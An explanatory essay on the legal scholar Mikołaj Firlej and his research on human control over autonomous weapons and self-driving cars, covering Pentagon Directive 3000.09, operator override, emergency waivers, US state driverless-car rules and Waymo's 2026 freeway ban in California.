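# Mikołaj Firlej on regulating military AI, autonomous drones and AI in finance

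## Firlej's career and the question behind his research

Mikołaj Firlej is a Polish legal scholar and venture capitalist. His academic work covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and government rules on what humans must still do. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) sets out his main published idea, that regulators should stop arguing over what "autonomy" means and instead specify where and how humans exercise control. His co-author, Araz Taeihagh, is a public policy scholar at the National University of Singapore. A year after the article appeared, Firlej co-founded Expeditions, a Warsaw fund that invests in young European defence companies.

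The public record on him is small, and a good part of it is Firlej describing himself.

### Career

In *Bio*, a page on his website, Firlej (2023) writes that philosophy has been his passion since high school and that at university he found ways to connect it with specific legal problems. He studied philosophy and socio-legal studies at the University of Warsaw and at Oxford, where he also took a master's degree in public policy and a doctorate in law. Outside the universities, he worked in the offices of the Polish and British prime ministers, for a US private investment firm and in the software business. He gives no dates for these jobs. AI Ecosystem's *Mikolaj Firlej Leader*, a first-person entry in an online directory, adds that he advised the two governments as a security analyst and policy adviser and took part in a UN Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. State delegations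 make up that group, and the entry doesn't specify when or in what capacity he attended, so this claim warrants some caution.

At Oxford, Firlej helped start the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs, part of the politics department. Accounts of his role differ: he "helped to establish" the Centre according to *Bio* and co-founded it according to the directory entry, while in *Policy*, Firlej (2023) also claims the original idea. He coordinated the Centre's development activities and supported its AI research programme. Its events included a workshop on applied AI, another called "Robotic Skies", and talks on space governance and on the trade in zero-day exploits (ways to attack software through flaws its makers do not yet know about), according to the Centre's *All Pages*.

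He then taught law at the University of Surrey. The university's undated staff list, *People*, gives his title as Lecturer in AI Law and Regulation, and in March 2023 he was also directing the university's Law and Technology Hub. He has probably left since, though the evidence isn't conclusive. The web address of his old staff profile now opens *Surrey Law School*, a general university page that doesn't name him, and the directory entry describes his Surrey teaching in the past tense.

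His job at Expeditions is easier to confirm. The NATO Innovation Fund (2026), an investor in the firm, named him in July 2026 as co-founder and general partner alongside Stanislaw Kastory. In *Expeditions Announces Lead Up to 150 Million Euro Fund*, Biggs (2025) reported that Firlej attributed his move into defence investing partly to "a genuine intellectual curiosity in the application of artificial intelligence in weapon systems".

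Firlej has not published much academic work. In *Research*, Firlej (2023) lists nine academic publications, starting with a 2011 conference paper on legal legitimacy. Two are contributions to reports by the Polish Economic Institute, one of which sketches twelve digital futures for Poland. Another, from 2012, is about the economist Friedrich Hayek's view of regulation. Hayek held that useful social rules often develop without anyone designing them. This idea, known as spontaneous order, was still among Firlej's research themes in 2023.

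Three of the nine concern human control over weapons, including the article with Taeihagh. The title of the second, from 2020, is a question about the difference between human control and human judgment. The third, *The problematisation of human control over lethal autonomous weapons* (Firlej, 2022), is a case study of one US department. Surrey's catalogue lists it as the Department of State, but Firlej's own list gives the Department of Defense. The catalogue is almost certainly wrong, because the Department of Defense issued the US policy on autonomous weapons and his other work on weapons is about that department.

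### The doctoral thesis

AI Ecosystem gives the only title found for Firlej's thesis, "The Problematisation of Autonomous Weapon Systems". Searches of Oxford's research archive found no entry for it, and so no date or abstract. He had the degree by March 2023, when he mentioned it in *Bio*.

According to Firlej, his thesis covers emerging regulatory standards for AI-augmented and autonomous weapon systems in the US Air Force. *Mikolaj Firlej*, a profile from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has nearly the same wording but refers to the US Department of Defense instead. The descriptions could both be accurate, since the Air Force is part of the Department of Defense. The thesis may examine department-wide policy using the Air Force as its case, but only the text could confirm this.

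The thesis title includes the word "problematisation", which social scientists associate with the French philosopher Michel Foucault and use for the way institutions come to treat something as a problem. Firlej and Taeihagh also use the verb, citing a collection of Foucault's interviews and writings. So Firlej may have asked in the thesis how American military officials came to see autonomous weapons as something that needed rules.

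Its conclusions are unknown. The conclusions of the 2020 article can't be used in their place, because that article has a second author, gives as much space to self-driving cars as to weapons, and takes its detailed targeting rules from the US Army, not the Air Force.

### Why "autonomy" makes a poor basis for rules

The article starts from a complaint about the word "autonomy", which dominates this field. Philosophers have not agreed on what autonomy is in a person, and applying the term to machines adds a dispute over whether machine autonomy is the same kind of thing or something different with the same name.

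One common way to clear this up is to sort machines into three grades. An automatic machine gives a simple mechanical response to its surroundings, as a tripwire does. An automated machine follows more complicated rules. An autonomous machine has some ability to learn for itself. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that in practice many machines fall somewhere in between. The grading also differs from the military definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on selecting and engaging targets and does not require learning. The Pentagon would call a gun that follows fixed rules, picks its own targets and fires on them an autonomous weapon, but under the three grades it would only be automated.

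A more careful approach breaks the machine's work into the four stages of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). The American fighter pilot John Boyd developed the loop as a model of decisions in combat. A system that guards a base against drones observes when its radar detects something moving. It orients when it compares the track with stored patterns and classifies the object as a drone rather than a bird. It decides when it chooses to shoot, and acts when it fires. The more of this work the machine can do without a person, the greater its autonomy.

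This gives a measure of sorts, but the measure has several parts. Drawing on the legal scholars William Marra and Sonia McNeil, Firlej and Taeihagh name three things that move a machine along the spectrum:

- how often an operator has to interact with it for it to work
- how well it carries out its task when the environment is uncertain
- how far it can handle the operational decisions that its mission requires

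A machine that needs little human input can still cope badly with changes in its surroundings, and the reverse is also possible. A factory robot might run for a week with nobody touching it, then fail when someone leaves a box in its path. A scout drone might need instructions from its operator every few minutes and still cope with smoke, wind and a missing bridge. Which of them is more autonomous depends on how much someone decides each factor should count, and that decision is not a technical one.

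Numbered scales don't solve this problem. The Society of Automotive Engineers has one for cars, the engineer Thomas Sheridan has one with ten levels, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory has one with eleven. None of them marks a point where automation stops and autonomy begins. The Air Force scale does at least allow for a machine that is highly autonomous at observing but hardly autonomous at deciding.

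Weapons add another complication because a single weapon combines several functions. The article lists four, taken from the political scientist Heather Roff. They are the trigger, which releases the force; targeting, which means selecting what to hit; navigation, which means finding the way there; and mobility, which is the movement itself. The article's two examples are precision-guided munitions, such as guided bombs and missiles, and the SGR-1, a Samsung sentry gun.

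| Function | Precision-guided munition | Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Targeting | Not autonomous | Autonomous, through motion detectors |
| Navigation | Autonomous in some cases | Not autonomous |
| Mobility | Autonomous | Not autonomous |

The munition performs two or three of the four functions itself, while the gun performs only one, but that one is finding targets, which worries people most. Going by the table, neither is an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense, since a person chooses the munition's target and a person fires the gun. A weapon that combined the munition's trigger with the gun's targeting would meet the definition, even though neither part is new.

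Firlej and Taeihagh object to this debate over definitions mainly because it keeps attention from the question of whether regulators should step in at the design of a system or at its operation by humans. They propose identifying where the human role is changing and writing rules for those places. They distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a system during use, from indirect control, which rests on justified trust in how the system will perform.

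"Human control" is vague too. The two authors acknowledge in a footnote that there is no agreement on how much human judgment counts as significant, or even on what to call it. Regulators also still need definitions, because somebody has to say which weapons the rules cover. The proposal therefore reduces the definitional problem without removing it, and replaces a bad question with better ones. Experts could argue at length about whether a sentry gun is autonomous, but an engineer can test whether a soldier is able to stop it from firing and measure how many seconds she has to do so.

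### Tracing a policy down to its rules

Firlej and Taeihagh examine what officials have written about human control to find out what it means. They argue that much of the existing scholarship tries to fit new technologies into familiar doctrine by asking whether an innovation complies with general principles of law. They ask the narrower question of what specific rules agencies develop when their government adopts a broad policy on human control.

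They call this step operationalisation and strictly distinguish it from implementation, which means carrying out the rules. Suppose a defence ministry decides that operators must be able to stop a weapon. Writing the technical requirement for a stop button and the instructions on when to press it is operationalisation, while crews using the button in the field is implementation. The article doesn't cover implementation, or outcomes such as whether the button reduces the number of mistaken strikes.

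The analysis begins with the main public statement of policy in each field. For weapons this is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, and for cars it is AV 3.0, federal guidance from 2018. The authors add other high-level plans, such as national security strategies and the Pentagon's roadmaps for unmanned systems, and then turn to more detailed material. For weapons, this includes the enclosures to the Directive, the Army's targeting rules, the Pentagon's procedure for setting requirements for new equipment, reports from an advisory panel called the Defense Science Board, and the rules for legal review of new weapons. For cars, it is mostly state legislation. The authors derive the types of control by comparing what all these texts require.

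The authors chose the two fields because the official positions on them were opposed. The Pentagon wanted more automation but had written human judgment into its policy, while the Department of Transportation had stopped assuming that a car needs a human driver.

Critics of top-down analysis object that it assumes policymakers have clearer aims, and more power over what happens next, than they do. On a bottom-up view, the lower-level officials who apply a policy are the ones who make it. Firlej and Taeihagh accept that a bottom-up or mixed approach is better for studying implementation, but they want to know how the government understands human control, so they start with the people who set the policy. The choice is slightly surprising given Firlej's interest in rules that nobody designed. A top-down approach works well enough for an army, which runs on written orders from above, but it suits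 cars less well, because the federal document was voluntary guidance and the states took different approaches.

The authors describe the main difficulty of such studies as deciding where a policy ends and its specification begins. In the weapons case they divide a single document, treating the Directive as the policy and its enclosures as part of the rules that specify it in more detail.

The article's sources nominally run from 2012, when the Pentagon issued the Directive and states first tried to regulate self-driving cars, to 2018, when AV 3.0 and a new National Defense Strategy came out. The article also uses a Pentagon roadmap from 2011. The Pentagon revised the Directive in 2023, so the article describes the older version.

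Secrecy is a more serious limit. Firlej and Taeihagh used only public documents, and some military rules are classified. They note that rules of engagement in particular, the directives on when, where and how forces may use force, may contain further detail on the tasks of human operators. Where the article reports that no guidance exists on some point, readers can safely conclude only that no public guidance existed, because there may have been classified guidance.

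The article has no evidence about what happens in practice either. The authors did not interview operators or observe exercises, and they say that studies of how people respond to the rules could add to their account. The text of a rule requiring a stop button can't show whether a tired operator with four seconds to spare would press it. None of the titles on Firlej's publication list suggests that he has since done such a study.

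## Human control over autonomous weapons: design rules and operator override

Firlej and Taeihagh found two kinds of human control in the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons. Control by design is the work that engineers, testers, trainers and lawyers do before anyone uses the weapon. Operator override, which they nickname "finger on the button" control, is a person's ability to stop or change what the weapon does while it is running.

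Control by design is indirect, while an override gives the operator direct control. A commander who sends out a tested weapon believes it will behave in the field as it did on the range, and she can believe this without knowing how its software works. The two kinds of control overlap somewhat, since an engineer has to decide at the design stage whether to include an override.

Military writers already had a vocabulary for this. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it picks targets and fires by itself, but a person can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in. Firlej and Taeihagh fit these terms into their typology, and their summary of the weapons rules comes down to this:

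| Type of control | Who engages the target | Who can intervene | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Human | Human | An active operator, and a system that finishes tasks in the time she and her commander intend |
| Human on the loop | Weapon | Human | An operator who is present, and a manual override that works at any time |
| Control by design | Weapon | Weapon or human | Testing, training and compliance with the law, but only legal review in cases of urgent need |

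A weapon with the human out of the loop falls in the last row. The full typology also includes remote control and control by "ethical code", which come mainly from the rules for cars.

### Why the Pentagon speaks of judgment

The central requirement of Directive 3000.09, in both its 2012 and 2023 versions, is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials deliberately left out the word "control", which they regard as misleading and too restrictive because it suggests a tool that needs human input at every moment.

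The US delegation to the UN expert group explained the choice in 2018 by distinguishing control from judgment. It said an operator could control every part of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgment if they were "only reflexively pressing a button" whenever the machine recommended a strike. The delegation also argued that people can exercise judgment through automation. For example, a commander might choose a missile that homes only on one type of radar.

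This is a fair point against treating an override button as proof of anything, but it shows only that control isn't enough. A commander with good judgment may still badly want the button if a school bus pulls up next to the radar after launch.

The word "appropriate" is also deliberately flexible. The United States holds that the appropriate level of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version of the Directive makes clear what an appropriate level is. Firlej and Taeihagh made the same objection to the 2012 version, which sets out procedures for ensuring the appropriate level without defining it.

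Other governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an article from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, lists Britain, France, China and South Korea among the phrase's supporters, and Israel, Russia and the US among those who reject it. Campaigners favour "control" because it is more likely to guarantee that people can reverse a machine's decision on a particular attack. In the typology's terms, the dispute is over whether control by design can ever be enough without override. Adopting the phrase wouldn't resolve much of this dispute, because "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". The US did accept "human control" for nuclear weapons in a political declaration from February 2023.

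The 2023 revision caused a smaller argument by changing "human operator" to "operator". The CEBRI article warns that this might one day permit "bots controlling bots", because a "person" in American law can be a company, and a company can make decisions through AI. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, dismisses the worry in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He is probably right, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system" and the revision still requires human judgment.

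### Legal review and testing

Suppose a company offers the US Army a small drone that looks for tanks and attacks them without asking anyone. Before the Army can field it, military lawyers have to carry out a weapons review, which turns on three questions:

- Does a treaty or customary law prohibit the weapon?
- Does it by nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering in its normal use?
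- Is it by nature indiscriminate in its normal use?

The tank drone would probably pass legal review. The lawyers can approve it outright, attach conditions, or list faults that the maker has to correct before another review. Their conditions can become part of the rules of engagement and crew training.

All three questions are about the weapon in general, and Firlej and Taeihagh report that many legal scholars don't consider existing autonomous weapons unlawful in themselves. But the lawfulness of a strike usually depends on the circumstances. A drone that is lawful on an empty plain could break the law by hitting a tank parked beside a hospital, where the attacker has to weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain. In 2020, they thought it particularly unlikely that machines could make such judgments with the technology of the time, though progress in AI since then may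 have weakened the point. Lawyers also can't answer the question about indiscriminate weapons without knowing how reliably the drone distinguishes a tank from a tractor, so the legal review depends heavily on test results.

Verification and validation establish whether the hardware and software meet their specification and suit the job, while test and evaluation puts the whole system through realistic trials. The Army also has to write tactics and train operators. Under the Pentagon's requirements process, the weapon's sponsor must determine whether the new capability is too dangerous for the benefit it offers.

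Testers can never cover every situation the drone might face. If only 40 yes-or-no conditions affected its behaviour, such as whether there is smoke, whether the tank is moving and whether snow covers it, there would be 2^40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Testing them all at one per second would take roughly 35,000 years.

Ordinary software is hard to test in every situation, but engineers can read its rules and concentrate on the cases where the rules change. Software that has learned from data has no such list of rules. If it also keeps learning in the field, a drone's behaviour can change after it has passed its tests. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that humans continuously watch most current systems and correct them when they make mistakes. A more autonomous weapon has less of this supervision, and its behaviour is also harder to predict. The Defense Science Board, which advises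 the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2016, when it described conventional test capabilities as "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts".

The argument applies fully only to weapons that keep learning after delivery. If engineers freeze the software before delivery, there are still far too many combinations to test, but the testers have tested the same version that is deployed.

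The Department of Defense's revised Directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), now requires testers to look for unanticipated emergent behaviour and to test again after changes to a fielded system. A weapon with a substantially different algorithm may also need new approval from senior officials. A weapon that changes a little every day would have to be tested every day, and the Directive contains no method for doing that.

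### Weapons A and B

The 2012 text of the Directive required a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it couldn't, it had to terminate the engagement or seek more input from a human operator. Firlej and Taeihagh treat this as the Directive's requirement for "finger on the button" control, but a weapon could comply by breaking off its attack automatically, without human intervention. Firlej and Taeihagh also found no specific guidance on how a human should carry out an override.

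They show why this matters with two imaginary weapons. In both cases, a human helps to frame the selection of targets at the start, and the weapon then chooses the specific target. Nobody can override Weapon A after that, so the human is out of the loop. An operator can override Weapon B but has very little time to do it, which raises the question of whether Weapon B is under human control.

Firlej and Taeihagh then describe a harder case, in which Weapon B starts to attack things outside the original selection of targets while fighting an enemy who also has an autonomous weapon. The enemy's weapon has no limits and will stop only when it has destroyed its opponent. The operator may leave her own side defenceless if she stops Weapon B, but it may kill people whom nobody chose to attack if she lets it continue. Firlej and Taeihagh ask what legal, ethical and technical criteria she should apply,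 but they don't answer the question.

Sometimes the operator won't have time to face the dilemma. In an invented example, an automatic gun guarding a base detects an object 900 metres away, approaching at 150 metres per second. The gun has to fire before the object comes within 300 metres, which leaves 600 metres, or four seconds, for a veto. The operator needs six seconds: one to notice the alarm, three to identify the object from the camera picture, one and a half to decide and half a second to press the button. The gun therefore fires two seconds before she can stop it.

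The button works perfectly, and an inspector who checked only the button would pass the gun. But in practice the gun is a Weapon A. To make it a real Weapon B, the engineers would have to extend the detection range to at least 1,200 metres, which would give the operator the six seconds. The 2023 Directive doesn't set a minimum veto time, but it defines an "operator-supervised" weapon as one that lets operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The gun would arguably fail that test. That matters because certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against equipment, not people, are exempt from approval by senior officials.

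The operator could also save time by assuming that the gun is right and letting it fire without spending three seconds on the camera. This would be an example of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's decision even when it is wrong. Firlej and Taeihagh cite research on this bias, along with findings that people often over- or underestimate what machines can do and that their skills can fade when machines take over the work. So even a long veto window might not help much. However, the study they cite on fading skills was about airline pilots, so it is still unclear how large the effect is among weapon crews.

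### The waiver for urgent need

Firlej and Taeihagh's main finding about weapons concerns the emergency waiver in the 2012 Directive, which senior officials could request from the Deputy Secretary of Defense in cases of "urgent military operational need". They read the waiver as covering the testing requirements and operator override, but not the legal review. On that reading, the tank drone could be sent to war in an emergency after passing only the legal review's three questions. The Directive didn't define urgent need, so officials could interpret it broadly. The Defense Science Board had recommended that rapid purchases rely on proven technology, but a weapon that learns is far from proven.

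This reading may be too strong even for the 2012 text. Breaking Defense (2023) describes the waiver, in both the old and new versions, as covering most aspects of the senior review, in which top officials approve certain autonomous weapons. Waiving that review isn't the same as waiving the requirements that reviewers check, although developers might be tempted to ignore those requirements if they know that nobody will check.

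The 2023 text requires three senior officials to approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. The waiver lifts those approvals and the accompanying section of checks. It doesn't mention the separate section on testing, the general rule about terminating an engagement or getting operator input, or the paragraph that makes the military services responsible for legal reviews.

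| Requirement | In an emergency under the 2012 text, as the article reads it | In an emergency under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Officials can waive it | Stays, but senior officials need not check it |
| Terminate or get operator input | Officials can waive it | Stays, but senior officials need not check it |
| Legal review | Stays | Stays under a separate paragraph, but senior officials need not check it |

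The finding no longer holds in its original form, because on paper all three safeguards now apply even in an emergency. But the waiver removes senior officials' check that the work has been done properly. The services that want the weapon would then largely judge their own work, although the Pentagon's operational testing office still evaluates the programmes it oversees.

The legal review may also be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Firlej and Taeihagh write that the US considers the duty to review new weapons part of customary international law, even though it never joined the 1977 treaty that contains the duty. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* says that the US does not accept the duty as custom and reviews weapons as a matter of policy. The revised Directive bases the reviews on other Pentagon directives, which is consistent with the second account but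 doesn't prove it. If that account is correct, the one safeguard that the 2012 waiver left in place was a policy that the Pentagon could rewrite.

Nobody outside the government knows whether officials have ever used the waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. Either no programme had met the conditions for review, or officials had waived it for those that did. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon was still not discussing the reviews that October.

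Firlej's Routledge chapter on human control came out in 2022, so it can't cover the revision. The university catalogue lists keywords for the chapter instead of an abstract. They range from legal reviews to smart ports and evidently describe the whole book, so we can't tell from them whether he still read the waiver the same way.

A further revision was due in early September 2026. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. News coverage up to early December mentions no new text, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense with concerns about a rushed update, and asked for information on safeguards in case the revision speeds up fielding,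 shortens testing or limits the judgment of commanders and operators. If the new text put testing under the waiver, the 2020 finding would be largely true again.

### What the typology leaves out

The biggest gap in the typology is tasking, a commander's decisions about where, when and against what to use a weapon. The Congressional Research Service has similarly explained "appropriate" judgment as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. With both Weapon A and Weapon B, a human first frames the selection of targets, but the typology separates them only by what happens afterwards.

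A commander might release Weapon A for ten minutes over a patch of open sea containing only enemy warships, while Weapon B roams a city for a day under a tired operator who holds a veto. Most people would say that Weapon A is under better control, although it ranks lower on control in the typology. Firlej and Taeihagh could reply that limits on where and when a weapon operates are part of control by design. Sometimes they are, but the commander chooses the sea or the city long after the engineers have finished the design. The 2023 revision moves towards recognising such limits by adding geographic area to the older limit on time.

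Another difficulty is that a human may be in the loop only because an order requires it. Just Security, a law and policy forum, pointed out in July 2026 that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but that the military fields them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A change in policy could move such a weapon from the top row of the typology to the bottom row without any change to the weapon itself. Regulators would want to know whether hardware, software or only a written instruction keeps the human in the loop.

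What counts as a weapon system may also be changing. CSIS argues for treating the software-driven kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If one program finds the target, another ranks it and a third recommends the missile, checking only the missile would miss most of the steps at which software could replace human judgment.

Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, discuss three remedies: meaningful human control, limits on system design and oversight across a weapon's whole life. The first two fit the typology easily. The third fits neither half neatly, because oversight continues after the design work is finished and doesn't require an operator to intervene. Firlej and Taeihagh did notice the lack of standards for continuous testing, so the third remedy extends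 their work more than it refutes it.

Suppliers can also impose limits, which a typology drawn from government rules does not cover. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercive actions.

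A treaty could also set limits. In *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in mid-November that the two countries looked set to oppose a push at a global meeting in Geneva to launch negotiations on legally binding rules. Negotiators would also have to settle which weapons the rules cover, because international forums had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons as of March, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

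## Human control outside the military: cars and financial services

In AV 3.0, its 2018 guidance on self-driving cars, the US Department of Transportation announced that federal vehicle rules would "no longer assume" that a driver is human or that a person is always on board. The words "driver" and "operator" could now also refer to software.

Although AV 3.0 is voluntary, Firlej and Taeihagh treat it as US policy in practice because the federal government had issued nothing more formal. The Department had a sensible reason for the change, since many older safety standards assumed a human driver. A rule about mirrors, for example, makes little sense for a car in which nobody uses them.

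The guidance uses the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, and Firlej and Taeihagh count cars from Level 3 upwards as autonomous. Up to Level 2, a human must supervise the car constantly and, as the article describes it, keep her hands on the wheel. At Level 3, she can let go but must take over when the car signals her to. A Level 4 car does all the driving even if nobody responds to that signal, and Level 5 is full automation.

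### Hands on the wheel

Firlej and Taeihagh use "hands on the wheel" to mean a person's ability to take over from a self-driving car. This is similar to a weapon operator's override and has the same weakness. They report that it was still unclear when a person should take back control and how the car should prompt them to do it. The driver-assistance systems of the time also gave many drivers false confidence.

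At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 29 metres every second. Suppose a driver is reading when the alarm sounds and needs six seconds to look up, understand the road and grab the wheel. The car will travel about 175 metres in that time, so a takeover rule is of little use if the hazard is 100 metres away.

States can't enforce vehicle safety standards that differ from federal ones, but there was no federal law on self-driving cars to differ from. They therefore wrote their own rules, and the article sorts these into four approaches:

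| Approach | Examples | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New Jersey, New Hampshire, Montana | No rule on whether the car needs a human driver |
| Driver on board | Illinois, Connecticut, Washington, D.C. | A licensed driver sits in the control seat, ready to use a manual override at any time |
| Remote operator | California | Nobody has to be in the car, but the company must link it to people who monitor it and can take over |
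| No driver on board | Florida, Michigan, Tennessee, Arizona, Georgia | The car can operate without a human driver in it |

Some places required a driver to be on board and ready, but none of them specified which driving tasks she had to perform, or when. The Pentagon's rules on overrides had much the same gap.

In California, one remote operator can watch several cars. The company must monitor each car continuously, maintain a two-way communication link and explain how it will monitor that link. Firlej and Taeihagh see this as combining direct and indirect control, because a person can step in, but only through equipment engineers built for that purpose. They conclude that California's model resembles the Pentagon's, with design requirements for normal operation and a human as the last resort.

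On the authors' reading of the 2012 Directive, the Pentagon could waive the override in an emergency, while California still required someone who could take over the car. The official positions would suggest that the military's rules were stricter.

The rules for cars and weapons are only partly similar, though, because they have different purposes. Firlej and Taeihagh found that states cared mainly about safety and saw the human driver as a temporary backup. If driverless cars turn out to injure fewer people, that reason for keeping a human driver disappears. Many people would object to a machine choosing whom to kill even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier. The typology covers who can intervene but not why anyone wants them to, so it doesn't show this difference.

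### Reliability and the unavoidable crash

In the rules for cars, control by design covers whether the system is reliable and predictable, and which principles it follows when it can't avoid an accident.

To make cars reliable, the Department of Transportation expected companies to use a mix of industry practice, consensus standards and voluntary guidance. It did not ask them, as the Pentagon asks weapons makers, to design their products so that a human could exercise appropriate judgment.

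States that allowed cars without a driver usually required the car to reach a "minimal risk condition" if something went wrong, for example by pulling over and stopping. Tennessee and California required automatic crash notification and a recorder that stores details such as speed, direction and location before an accident. Most states required a permit, but Arizona did not. North Carolina didn't require the operator of a self-driving car to have a driving licence, but it did require an adult to accompany any child under 12.

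The article is unclear about California's design rules. It reports that the state required steering wheels and brake pedals unless the company had a federal waiver, but later lists California among the places where companies could already run cars without them. The waiver may explain the discrepancy, but the article doesn't say so.

Firlej and Taeihagh found no minimum "vision test" for a self-driving car's ability to identify other vehicles, pedestrians and signs, although human drivers have to read an eye chart to get a licence. An international standard called ISO 26262 covers hardware and software malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working, but not flaws in the design of an algorithm. A separate standard on the safety of the intended function covers cases where the camera works but the software misidentifies a white lorry as sky. The US government hadn't made ISO 26262 mandatory,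 and the states didn't require independent assessors to check companies' safety procedures.

The other half of control by design concerns what a car should do when it is certain to hit someone. Suppose its brakes fail and it can continue towards three pedestrians or swerve into one. A consequentialist programmer, who judges actions by their results, would make it swerve. A deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results, might not let it steer at a person who was otherwise safe. AV 3.0 recommended extra software assessments for imminent crashes but didn't specify what the car should do, and the states had no ethical guidelines for developers.

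Firlej and Taeihagh call this control by "ethical code" and consider it a particularly human kind of control, because somebody has to choose the principles deliberately. That is true, but the person who chooses them is a developer. The passenger has no influence over the decision, and without public guidelines the regulator has little. It is a stretch to put this in the same category as a driver steering the car.

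### What the authors recommend

Firlej and Taeihagh want regulators to put more work into technical standards, the consensus guidelines that recognised bodies approve. These standards are less binding on companies than legal rules, and Firlej and Taeihagh think they suit changing technology better. They ask the US departments to clarify their position on such standards and to speed up developing them where none exist.

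For indirect control, they recommend standard procedures for measuring, testing and certifying what a system can do, especially when something fails. They also want an ethics certification programme covering transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias. This second proposal doesn't fit the problem very well, because the maker of a transparent, accountable and unbiased car would still have to decide whether it swerves.

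For direct control, they want standards for operators' qualifications, the manual override and the communication links. They found that the main standards bodies had paid less attention to this kind of control. They also stress that an override works only in combination with the rest of the machine, so standards have to cover how people and automatic functions interact. This is probably their most useful recommendation, because someone would have to specify how long a takeover takes and what the operator can see when asked to act.

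They also complain that new AI standards keep appearing without shared definitions, and they want the basic terms settled. This is somewhat ironic, given their impatience with the debate over "autonomy". The two positions are compatible if the terms to settle are narrower, such as "override" or "remote operator", but international committees could easily get stuck on those too.

### Waymo and the freeway ban

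Firlej and Taeihagh wrote when driverless cars were mostly an experiment. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now runs driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas, so there is some evidence about what happens without a driver.

Waymo's safety record looks good. Its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to company figures quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The comparison covers 271 million driverless miles, and the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, or roughly 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8.

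Waymo produced these numbers about itself, and the human figures are estimates, so Loupia's caution about the method is fair. But an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% lower rate over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical and points out that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the cars are probably a good deal safer than people on the roads where they have mostly driven.

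Those roads were probably mostly city streets. Waymo only began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them the following May, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. By then its cars had driven past ramp closure signs and into active work zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents and a recall of 4,000 cars. Waymo worked on the problem and began restoring freeway rides on 29 July.

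Despite the fix, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The company then paused freeway rides in every market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

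The passengers were not in control of these cars. Elliot Slade "felt utterly helpless" when his Waymo went through cones and past construction trucks in May with the police behind it (SFist, 2026). Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had expected some unease of this kind. She noted that riders give up control and may find this more worrying at 65 miles per hour, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*.

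Under California's rules, the remote operator is supposed to replace the driver. But an operator who watches several cars can't look closely at all of them, so she depends partly on the cars to flag trouble. This works when a car detects that it is stuck. A car whose software has classified a closed road as open won't flag the closure, and it travels another 29 metres for every second that she doesn't notice. This car counts as having a human on the loop in the typology, though there may be nobody supervising it in practice.

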